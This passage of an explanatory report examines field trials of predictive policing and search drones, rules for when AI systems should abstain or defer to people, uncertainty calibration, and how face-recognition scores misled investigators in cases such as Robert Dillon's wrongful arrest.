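Unlike the anti-poaching trials, some police trials have compared forecasts with normal practice. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the earthquake-style model behind PredPol. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst drew separate maps, and a random draw decided which one officers received. The maps had the same format, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were told to spend any spare time on patrol in the boxes marked on the map. The trial covered 510 days.

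Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. That figure compares average patrolling in the boxes with no patrolling, so it doesn't measure the algorithm's advantage over the analysts. The estimated reduction on analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Officers also have more spare time on quiet days, so some of the link between more patrolling and less crime may exist because low crime leads to more patrolling.

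Crime was almost the same whether officers used the algorithm's maps or the analyst's. In the Southwest division, 981 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars occurred on the 117 days when officers had the algorithm's maps, and 986 on the 117 days when they had the analyst's. A 4% greater reduction with the algorithm would be about 40 crimes, but chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 90 either way, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. The algorithm did save analysts time, since each had spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day on the maps. Two of the paper's authors co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

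In Shreveport, the police built their own model and randomly assigned three districts to use its maps and three to keep targeting recent clusters of crime. Compared with the same months of the previous year, crime fell by about 40 offences per district in the districts using the maps and 24 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. RAND could not tell whether the approach had failed or the police had barely tried it. Commanders never held the monthly meetings planned for agreeing on tactics, and officers' hours on the project fell from 1,149 in June to 351 in December.

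*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different ways for police to use crime forecasts. The trial randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. One group worked as usual. In the other three, a program called HunchLab chose three boxes per district, each about the size of a city block, for one eight-hour shift a day. One of these groups only told officers about the boxes at roll call. The second also sent a dedicated marked car, and the third a dedicated unmarked car. The trial ran for three months on property crime in 2015 and, after a new random assignment, for three months on violent crime.

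Property crime was 31% lower where marked cars patrolled, but the interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. The other property-crime results showed little effect. Violent crime was higher in the roll-call and marked-car groups, though the paper reports those differences as non-significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects. For the marked cars, "inconclusive" would be more accurate because the interval is so wide. Even a clear success would not have shown whether the forecasts were useful, because no group sent a dedicated car to places that officers had chosen without the software.

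The products did not last in the form that police tested. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and its maker, by then called Geolitica, wound down in 2023. HunchLab's maker sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company, which renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. RAND judged that the manual work behind the Shreveport maps was unsustainable beyond about six months.

### Drone searches

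Field evidence on search drones is weaker. Norwegian police began a drone trial in 2019 and found that drones located relatively few missing people. According to Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations*, the police drone unit then developed standard search patterns. Pilots tilt the camera at 75 degrees, fly at about 100 metres and cross wooded ground from several directions, because a tree that hides someone on one pass may not hide them on the next. The national service began in 2022, and in its first year the unit noted a significant increase in finds.

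Nilsen gives no figures, and there was no comparison group. The increase could come from the new patterns, but also from better cameras, more experienced pilots or easier searches. The unit could have tested the patterns by hiding volunteers and randomly choosing which crews used them. A similar test would work for AI image spotters. Every crew would fly the same route, half of them with the software switched on, and the testers would compare how many volunteers each crew found and how long it took.

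### Rare events and plans that people do not follow

A field trial can easily have too few crimes to detect an effect. In Philadelphia, the target areas in the five control districts had 68 property crimes and only 24 violent crimes in three months. A trial needs about 140 crimes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 31% reduction, and about 1,500 for a 10% reduction. At Philadelphia's property crime rate, reaching 1,500 would take more than five years. Differences between districts would increase the number of crimes needed.

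When the harm they care about is rare, testers can measure a more common outcome that tracks it, such as snares found or minutes to reach a casualty. They can also pool results from several forces or parks that use the same trial design. A school district that expects a gun once in many years cannot use a field trial to measure how many guns its detector misses. It can use the trial to measure false alarms and response times, and staged tests to measure misses.

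Officers also depart from the plan. Researchers who rode along in Philadelphia recorded officers' activity every 15 minutes and found that they drifted in and out of the target areas during a shift. Ratcliffe and colleagues still counted every crime in the assigned areas, whether or not officers were there, an approach called intention to treat. Suppose a map would cut burglary by 20% if officers always followed it, but they follow it half the time. The trial would then show roughly a 10% cut, which is what the force would get in practice. Comparing only the shifts when officers followed the map would be misleading, because they may skip their assigned areas on the busiest days.

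The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial, recommends that both groups put in the same effort and that researchers check what officers actually do. It also suggests comparing the forecast map with the ordinary hot-spot map to see whether using the forecast would change where officers go. If both maps mark the same blocks, there is no reason to run the trial.

### Who bears the risk of a trial

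In a field test, the comparison group goes without something that might help. Mohler and colleagues rejected a control group with no policing as unethical and compared the algorithm with existing practice instead. A search service should likewise keep its dogs, helicopters and ground teams in both groups. Withholding new software at random is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it will help or mislead the search. The case for withholding it is much weaker if it can run on video that crews have already checked, because it then takes almost no resources from the search.

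Enforcement trials can harm people who never agreed to take part. Officers in one Shreveport command stopped people for minor violations in the predicted squares and searched those with serious records or warrants. The Los Angeles researchers could not collect detailed logs of officers' actions, so their results cannot show whether the algorithm's maps led to more stops of innocent people. Anti-poaching work carries similar risks. Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) reports that surveillance meant to protect wildlife has led to harassment and violence against local people, although the piece does not concern the PAWS trials.

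A trial should therefore count stops, searches, uses of force and complaints in both groups, and treat them as results alongside crime.

### A stopping rule

Before a trial starts, researchers should write down when it will end. If they check the results repeatedly and stop at the first significant one, they will too often conclude that a useless system works. With five equally spaced checks, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of this mistake is about 14%.

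In Shreveport, property crime fell by a statistically significant 35% in two of the three districts with maps over the first four months, relative to their comparison districts. The trial as a whole showed no significant effect over all seven months. The early fall may have been real, since officers worked far more hours on the project in those months, but a department that stopped in September would have announced a success that it could not sustain. The police decided late in the trial to extend it into December because they had money left over.

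For a trial in which officers stop people after an alert, a rule could look like this, supposing that the police expect at most 2% of the stops to be wrongful:

- The trial ends after 12 months, with no extension.
- Police pause it if officers wrongly stop four people in the first 50 stops, or nine in the first 200.
- They pause it after a single case in which officers point a gun at an innocent person or injure one because of an alert.
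- They end it as uninformative if officers follow the agreed procedure in fewer than half of cases for two months running.

If the real rate of wrongful stops is 2%, the limits of four and nine would halt the trial by chance less than 5% of the time. If the rate is 6%, they would halt it more than 80% of the time. A force that considers 2% too high can recalculate the limits.

A search trial also needs a rule for stopping early if the software works, because each extra month keeps a useful tool from some teams. The researchers could plan one check at the halfway point and give the software to every team if the benefit is so large that chance alone would produce it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Whoever applies the rule should be independent of both the vendor and the commanders who chose the system.

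## When the system should refuse or hand the decision to a person

A system that did well in a field trial will still encounter cases it cannot assess, such as when snow covers its camera, or when the missing person is a child and its records cover only adult hikers. Its designers have to decide in advance what should happen in those cases.

### Four ways of not answering

The system can reject an unusable input. If a face is too blurred, for example, the software returns an error instead of calculating a similarity score. It can abstain when the input is usable but the evidence is too weak, for instance when two people's custody photographs score almost equally well. It can defer the decision to a person. Its makers can also have it decline a whole kind of request, such as judging from a face whether somebody is a criminal, however sharp the picture is.

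When the system rejects a picture, the user needs a better one, and when it abstains, the user needs other evidence. Deferring to a person works only if somebody is on duty to answer. When the system declines a request, it should explain why, so that the user doesn't keep trying with new pictures.

The display also has to distinguish a missing answer from a negative one. If a gun detector shows the same blank screen when the corridor is safe and when the camera is blocked, the operator will assume the corridor is safe. The same problem occurs in search software. If a drone's image spotter finds 80% of people in clear pictures but abstains on 40% of pictures because of fog, its probability of detection is only 48%. The search leader should use that figure to update the map after a flight that finds no one.

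### The three-way rule

The single threshold from the earlier section on costs is for choosing between acting and doing nothing. Handing the case to a person is a third option with its own cost, *D*.

Suppose a camera in a wildlife reserve takes a picture at night of what may be a poacher. Sending a patrol to an empty spot costs 10 units (*F*), ignoring a real poacher costs 40 (*M*), and having a duty officer study the picture costs 2 (*D*). If *p* is the probability that the poacher is real, the expected costs are:

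- (1 − *p*)*F* for sending the patrol
- *pM* for doing nothing
- *D* for handing the picture to the officer

Handing the decision to an officer has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when *p* > *D* ÷ *M*, and lower than sending the patrol when *p* < 1 − *D* ÷ *F*. With *D* = 2, *M* = 40 and *F* = 10, the officer should see every picture with a probability between 5% and 80%. Below 5% the software can discard the picture, and above 80% it can send the patrol directly. Handing over reduces the expected loss most at 20%, where sending the patrol and doing nothing each have an expected loss of 8 units, compared with 2 for handing over.

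This rule is a version of one that Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two classes, in which every error has a loss of 1, rejecting a case has a loss of *c*, and the system rejects when the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. In the poaching example this range is lower, because a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

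The rule needs accurate probabilities. If the software assigns 90% to pictures it gets right only 60% of the time, it will send patrols when it should have asked the officer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

It also assumes that the officer never makes mistakes and responds instantly. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) works out when a robot should ask about an instruction instead of carrying it out or refusing it. Asking is worthwhile only if the loss from asking plus the expected loss from later mistakes is lower than the loss from the better of the other two options.

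The same correction applies to the officer. Let *r* be the cost of the officer's time, *a* the share of false alarms that the officer wrongly approves, and *m* the share of real cases lost because the officer rejects them or decides too late. Handing over then costs *r* + (1 − *p*)*aF* + *pmM* on average. Comparing this with the other two options gives a band from

(*r* + *aF*) ÷ ((1 − *m*)*M* + *aF*) to ((1 − *a*)*F* − *r*) ÷ ((1 − *a*)*F* + *mM*).

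| The officer's performance (*r* = 2) | Hand over when the probability is between |
|---|---|
| No errors and no delay | 5% and 80% |
| Wrong in 10% of cases | 8% and 54% |
| Also too late for another 20% of poachers | 10% and 33% |
| Also too late for another 40% | 14% and 24% |
| Also too late for another 60% | Never |

In the last row, one of the other two options is better than handing over the decision at every probability, so the reserve should return to the single threshold of 20%. It could also send the patrol while the officer studies the picture, and turn it back if the officer finds nothing. That removes most of the delay but adds some wasted walking.

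The officer's delay depends partly on how wide the band of referred cases is. If each picture takes three minutes to review, more than 20 an hour will form a queue, and the officer will reach even the clearest ones late. Before setting the band, the designers should count how many past cases would have fallen inside it on a busy night.

### Checking the input

Some inputs should never reach the three-way rule, because the model's probability for them would be meaningless. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available checks by what they examine, using software that finds the runway for a landing aircraft as its example. One check tests whether the system is within the operating conditions its designers specified, which for a search drone might include height, light and rain. Another compares the input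 with the training data. A third looks for signs of a likely error in the model's internal activity and outputs. The checks can disagree, since a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

The simplest checks measure image quality, such as whether a face is in focus, how many pixels it covers and whether it is turned away. However, a sharp picture of a stranger who resembles the suspect passes all of them. These checks can also increase misses, as stricter face-detection settings did in the staged trial of live facial recognition. Testers should report rejections for each group of people, because a check that discards dark pictures may discard some groups' faces more often than others'.

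Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder. Most methods use the trained model itself, treating an input as unfamiliar if the model's probabilities are spread over several answers or if its internal representation of the input lies far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither sign shows whether the input is of a new kind. A model trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

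Researchers trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common distance-based method scored 0.537 at ranking the dogs as unfamiliar, barely better than guessing. The model had never needed to learn how cats differ from dogs, so its representations of the two were similar. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Similarly, a gun detector trained on guns, phones and umbrellas could give a high gun score to an object that was not in its training pictures.

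Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on medical and industrial images. Most did worse when the unfamiliar item looked unlike the thing the model was trained to examine. In pictures of skin lesions, which are reddish, one widely used method scored 31.5% higher at detecting red ink marks than black ones. The researchers also recoloured the same objects to check that colour caused the difference. This is a problem for designers who expect the strangest objects to be the easiest to catch. If thermal cameras produce the same effect, a check on a drone's person-detection model would detect unfamiliar warm objects more reliably than unfamiliar cold ones.

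These detectors are still useful as an extra trigger for handing a case to a person, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the input is ordinary.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the developers of a gun detector have 99 past alerts and know which ones involved a real gun. For each alert, they calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave the true answer, so a large number means the model did badly. They take the 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.70. For a new alert, the software keeps every answer the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%. If the model gives 85% to "gun" and 15% to "no gun", only "gun" remains. If it gives 60% and 40%, both remain and the alert goes to a person.

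The set will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both answers. The guarantee assumes the new alerts come from the same mixture of situations as the old ones, in no special order, which statisticians call exchangeability. KnowNo, a robot planner that Derner describes, asks a person for help whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one action.

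*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can reach 90% average coverage by covering every familiar kind of case and failing systematically on unfamiliar ones. An average guarantee can also be useless for rare objects. If developers calibrate on ordinary video in which one view in 100 million contains a gun, a system that always answers "no gun" would meet any realistic coverage requirement and never find a gun. Calibrating separately on staged footage of guns would fix this, but a 99% guarantee for guns would then need at least 99 independent staged cases.

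The guarantee can also fail badly when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) describes five models trained to detect kidney disease on records from a hospital in India and then tested on patients in Boston. The sets contained the true answer for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients but only 21% to 25% of the Boston ones, against a target of 90%. Four of the five models still gave a single answer for at least 80% of the Boston patients, so handing only ambiguous sets to a person would have caught few of the errors. One model gave every Boston patient a single answer and was right for 24%, the same score as calling every patient ill. This was a harsh test, with 97 patients and seven of the 24 inputs filled in from the Indian data. A number-plate or poaching model moved to a new country could fall similarly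 short of its target.

Smaller changes have less predictable effects. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the true answer fell by 0.1 percentage points for one task and by 77.1 points for another. Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks, so they could not show which ones had large drops. In the tasks with the largest drops, the models became more certain as their predictions became less accurate.

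Lee found that a model's reliance on its single most important input was a better warning sign. Across the eight tasks, this reliance correlated at 0.83 with the size of the drop, though one task with heavy reliance showed almost no drop, and the link was much weaker for neural networks. A park could apply the same check to its patrol software. If one input, such as distance to a road, dominates the predictions, a new road is a reason to stop trusting the probabilities until rangers have collected new records.

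The method sometimes works even when its assumption fails. In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026), the calibration data came from different flight conditions and a different controller, yet the predicted range contained the true value in 716 of 790 samples (90.6%), against a target of 90%. All 790 samples came from one flight, so they are much weaker evidence than 790 independent samples would be.

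### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses only the model's chance of being right. In learning to defer, the software also estimates the person's chance. It trains on cases that come with both the true answer and a person's answer, and hands a new case over when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. For example, a ranger might read tracks in mud correctly 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the model, but do no better than the model on grainy night pictures. The software would then hand over the tracks and keep most of the night pictures. The basic version counts all errors equally, so a police force or park would have to add weights for how bad false alarms and misses are.

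It also assumes that people are equally good all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a person's recent accuracy and hands over fewer cases when it drops. In an image-sorting test, it beat a system that assumed constant human accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The test used simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, but one of the three was too small to distinguish from chance.

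*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with workload, with each case handed to the person adding to that workload. The software takes more decisions as the person tires. That is reasonable for sorting pictures, but in armed stops it would reduce human checking when the operator is least able to notice a mistake. A force should bring in a rested operator instead.

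The choice of which cases to hand over can make people less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods handed over about 10% of all cases, they handed over 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to each sort 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Participants recognised 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of the pictures showed smooth ones, compared with 72% when the two kinds were equally common. They seem to have expected a mixture and switched to the wrong answer after a long run of identical ones.

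The participants were untrained and received no feedback, so operators may behave differently. But nearly every gun alert that reaches an operator is false, so operators see a very unbalanced set of cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the cases they receive may be unbalanced, which is easy to do.

### When the model is confidently wrong

All of these methods fail on some cases to which the model gives a high probability, and asking people to check only the doubtful cases leaves those errors in place. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten, along with the AI's answers and probabilities. Participants scored 60.5%. A rule that used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would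 have scored 69.5%. This is a useful gain, but the researchers calculated it afterwards from the same participants' responses. The rule would also have corrected only 31% of the AI's errors.

The system should hand some decisions to a person regardless of the model's confidence. The most important trigger is the severity of the response. If officers would draw weapons, a person should check the alert even at a stated confidence of 99.9%, unless the delay would do more harm than the check could prevent. The age of a record is another trigger, so a stolen-car entry that nobody has confirmed for a month should go to a person however clearly the camera read the plate. Disagreement between two independent sources, such as a face match and a phone record that puts the suspect in another city, should also trigger a handover.

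Checking a random sample of confident cases would reveal errors that no trigger was designed to catch. Suppose the poaching software discards 1,000 pictures a week with an average stated probability of 1%, and the duty officer looks at 50 of them. If the 1% is right, the officer should find a poacher about once every two weeks. Finding five in one week would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks, so it would be strong evidence that the stated probabilities were too low. Sampling also helps with learning to defer. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely hands cases over cannot detect when a tired person has recovered.

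### When nobody answers

If the system abstains and nobody takes over, a default applies, such as officers letting a man walk past or a rescue team waiting in a car park. That default may prevent a wrongful armed stop when a gun detector abstains, but it may leave someone on a mountain when a search map does. Designers have to choose the default as carefully as the threshold for abstaining.

When the system gives no output, the best available probability is the base rate for cases of that kind, and the single-threshold formula still applies. For the gun detector with one gun in 100 million views, the threshold would be about one in a million even if missing a gun were a million times as bad as sending armed officers to an innocent person. That threshold is 100 times the base rate, so the default should be no armed response. Somebody should still find out why the camera failed, since a person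 bringing a gun might have covered it.

When a walker is missing, the probability that somebody needs finding is close to 100% from the start. Doing nothing is almost never the better choice, and when the software abstains, the teams lose only its advice about where to search. Suppose its map would give them a 50% chance of finding the walker before dark, and a simple circle around the last known position would give 35%. The abstention lowers the chance by 15 percentage points if the leader switches to the circle at once, and by all 50 if the leader waits all afternoon for a map that never comes.

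| System | Default when there is no answer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Live face match | Officers do not stop the person | Officers look for wanted people from photographs |
| Number-plate reader | Officers do not stop the car | The control room checks the plate and the record by hand |
| Gun detector | No armed response | The operator checks other cameras, and the usual entry checks continue |
| Search map | Teams start searching | A distance circle, adjusted by the search leader |
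| Drone image spotter | The ground counts as unsearched | A person watches the video, or searchers go on foot |
| Patrol planner | Rangers go out | The last approved random schedule |

The defaults in the table assume ordinary stakes. If the unreadable plate may belong to a car carrying an abducted child, *M* is far larger and the base rate near the scene is higher, so officers should follow the car while the control room checks.

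A fallback has to work even when the AI fails. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen, where a leak can explode. An input guard checks that the sensor data are complete and in range, a monitor watches the AI, and a human supervisor can override it. A separate, conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches a dangerous concentration, whatever the AI predicts. A fault in the guard or the monitor can cause unnecessary action, but it cannot disable the shutdown.

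Search and police work rarely has an automatic shutdown, so it needs a written procedure for handing control to a person. The procedure should name who takes over, how long they have to answer and what happens if they don't. A search team should also have paper maps and a way to draw a distance circle without a network connection. Teams need to practise the procedure, because a leader who has used the software for two years will be slow to draw a search plan by hand at night.

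### General-purpose language models

Officers and volunteers can also put these questions to a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. A single policy for all such requests would be a mistake, as three examples show.

A language model should decline to identify a suspect from a photograph unless it has been connected to a database of custody photographs. Without one, any name it gives comes from its training data, which cover famous people best, and the user gets no tested similarity score.

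**Ranking people by threat.** A ranking always puts somebody at the top, even if nobody on the list is dangerous. Suppose one person among 10,000 will commit an attack, and the model places that person in its top ten half the time. That would be an impressive result, but on average 9.5 of the ten people would not be attackers. The model should decline to rank people by threat too, unless a force has tested it for that purpose and uses the list only to decide which files a person reads first.

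**Planning a search.** Refusing to plan a search is usually worse than giving a flawed plan, because delay is dangerous and a search leader can easily inspect and change the plan. The model should give a plan, state its assumptions and leave the decision to the leader. Software around the model can enforce the most important limits. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) describes a language-model agent that assigns drones to parts of a search area. The agent may send a drone only if its battery holds enough energy for a safe return.

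AI providers' policies already make a similar distinction. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and predictions of criminal risk based solely on someone's traits or profile. They also required human review before customers automated high-stakes decisions in law enforcement. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 banned tracking people without their consent, including through facial recognition and predictive policing. Neither company banned using its models to plan a rescue. Providers revise these rules often, so a force building on a model needs to check the current text.

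A written policy does not ensure that the model recognises a forbidden request. A user can ask for a threat ranking outright, or ask the model to sort the same case notes "by urgency". Derner reports earlier findings that switching between equivalent wordings shifted an agent's rate of action by tens of percentage points. Telling models the consequences of errors helped little in some studies, though it helped more with models that reason before answering.

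Derner had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each with and without a reasoning step, carry out, question or refuse written instructions to robots. Derner set the penalty at 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for needlessly questioning a clear one. On household instructions, the models averaged penalties between 0.57 and 0.83 per instruction when prompted directly, told the penalties in the prompt, or left to plan without a guard. A separate decision rule, fitted on 432 labelled examples, averaged 0.28.

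The rule combined ten sampled answers with the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The ratings were needed because the ten answers were often identical, which does not show whether the chance of error is 1% or 20%. Two of the six set-ups never carried out a clear instruction under a rule based on the answers alone.

With the full rule, the system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, which by the 3 ÷ *n* rule is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. In new settings, the full rule was significantly better than the alternatives in about half the comparisons and never significantly worse. Derner had seen test results before defining the candidate rules, so the figures may be somewhat too favorable. No robot moved in these tests, and larger models may do better. Still, an agency that wants a language model to hand over difficult cases should constrain it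 with a tested rule rather than rely on the prompt.

Refusing can do less harm than answering even if some users then switch to a worse tool, which is the usual objection to refusing. If answering would do harm *h*, a share *s* of refused users would switch to another tool, and that tool would do harm *k*, then refusing does less harm when *sk* < *h*. For example, if half of users would switch, refusing does less harm unless the other tool is at least twice as harmful.

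For suspect identification by police, the objection is weak. A force that a chatbot turns away can use specialist face-search software with published test results, trained operators and an audit record, which is better than relying on a chatbot's guess. The objection is stronger for a private user, who may go to a public face-search website with none of these checks. It is strongest for a volunteer rescue team with no search software, whose alternative may be to guess. A model can also decline part of a request and help with the rest. If an investigator asks who is in a blurred picture, the model can decline to name anyone and suggest evidence that does not depend on the face, such as travel records, phone location or a witness who knows the suspect.

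## Telling operators how sure the system is

An operator who takes over a case from the system has to decide how much to trust its output, and the display can make that easier or harder. In one Florida investigation, the lead officer received a name and the figure 93%.

### The Dillon case

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He is suing the city, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. What follows is his side of the story, from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed for him.

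The morning after the incident, an officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. In the photos, the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, circulated the images to nearby agencies. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed him. O'Connell wrote in his notes that a face recognition search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe the email left out how many other candidates the software returned and their scores.

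O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photo from a line-up of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. But she had earlier called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon was unlikely to be one because he lived 300 miles away. Number-plate cameras in the county had no record of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident or the days either side of it.

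The warrant application included the 93% figure but omitted the phone call, the "regular customer" remark and the number-plate search. A deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August 2024, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

The police department's written policy already described face recognition results as "strictly investigative leads", and the Jacksonville sheriff has said he would probably throw out an officer who offered such a result as grounds for an arrest. But the judge received the number without the rule. A better display might not have been enough, since O'Connell applied for the warrant despite having other reasons to doubt the match.

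### What the 93% measured

Each maker of face recognition software chooses its own scale for the similarity score. An expert's affidavit published by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019) describes systems that show a percentage such as "96.03%", a whole number with no stated maximum, or no score at all. A percent sign makes the score look like a probability, but a score of 93% does not mean that 93 of 100 similar results are correct.

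It is unclear which software produced Dillon's 93. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) said the search used Florida's statewide system, but the amended complaint no longer includes that claim. That system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photos.

The size of the gallery and the quality of the photo both affect how often a score of 93 is right. Let *q* be the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, *t* the chance that the culprit's stored image scores 93 or more, *s* the chance that a stranger's image does, and *N* the number of images. Over many searches, the share of faces scoring 93 or more that belong to the right person is

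*qt* ÷ (*qt* + *Ns*).

Suppose that the person in the photo is in the database in half of searches (*q*), and that the system wrongly matches a photo to one in 10 million images of other people (*s*). Suppose also that when the person is in the database, the system finds them 95% of the time from a clear photo and 30% of the time from a poor one (*t*). With a million images in the database, 100 searches using clear photos would return about 47.5 correct faces and 10 wrong ones, so about 83% of the returned faces would be correct.

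| Images in the gallery | Correct at 93 or more, clear photo | Correct at 93 or more, poor photo |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98% | 94% |
| 1 million | 83% | 60% |
| 38.5 million | 11% | 4% |

A larger gallery is also more likely to contain the culprit, but even if the largest one always did, the figures in the last row would rise only to 20% and 7%. These inputs are invented, and better software would have a much smaller *s*, but an officer who sees only "93" cannot tell which row or column applies.

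In the largest gallery, nearly four strangers would score 93 or more in an average search. An investigator who saw four or five names with similar scores would be less likely to treat one of them as the answer.

An earlier Florida case shows that a warning can also get lost before it reaches the officer. In 2015, undercover police photographed a man who sold them cocaine, and software returned Willie Lynch as a possible match with "only one star of confidence", according to Lux's *Facing the Future* (2020). Dillon's lawyers write that an analyst nevertheless sent officers Lynch's photo and criminal history and described him as the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false. Whether or not it was, the officers needed to see the one-star rating and an explanation of what it meant.

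### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people in the street. An agent photographs a face, and the app searches government records for a name and sometimes an immigration status.

In October 2025, agents detained a woman in Woodburn, Oregon, and one of them photographed her with ICE's facial recognition app. It returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned somebody else. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a border official's testimony that both names were wrong. An agent who sees "similar person" can tell that the software found a resemblance, but not how often such results are correct. The judge in a lawsuit over the arrests wrote that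 nothing short of fingerprints would have provided certainty.

404 Media reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has nevertheless told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which agents should trust over a birth certificate. Civil liberties groups objected in a letter published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025), pointing out that a 2023 directive from ICE's parent department forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. They also wrote that Customs and Border Protection, which built the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

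The government describes the app as a lawful tool that supports accurate identity checks. Officials say agents have used it more than 100,000 times, and that it has sped up arrests and reduced detentions of people with legal status, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. The drop in detentions is plausible, because a quick check could clear someone agents would otherwise have detained. But officials gave no comparison of detentions with and without the app.

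The department also says that the app applies a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian news report. The report also cites an estimate of about 200 million photos. If the app wrongly matched only one in a billion photos of other people, a search of 200 million photos for somebody who was not among them would still return a wrong face about 18% of the time. With 20 million photos, the figure would be about 2%. The department could show how reliable the app's matches are by publishing how often fingerprints later confirmed them.

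A confidence score can be worse than none if nobody has checked its accuracy. Agents in Oregon used Elite, a map app that shows where people who have had some contact with the immigration system may live. The Daily Beast reports that one agent testified the app "could say 100 percent, and it's wrong", because the person doesn't live there. This agent knew to make further checks. Officers elsewhere may not, and Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app for verifying immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies.

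The court in Oregon restricted warrantless arrests in February 2026, and the government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order concerned whether agents had assessed the risk of escape, so it did not decide how they may use the app.

### Formats for uncertainty

Designers can express the same doubt in several ways. The table uses invented examples.

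| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "3% chance that this is a gun" | Readers can confuse it with a similarity score or with the detector's overall accuracy |
| Natural frequency | "Of 100 alerts like this, 3 were real" | It needs enough past alerts that really were similar |
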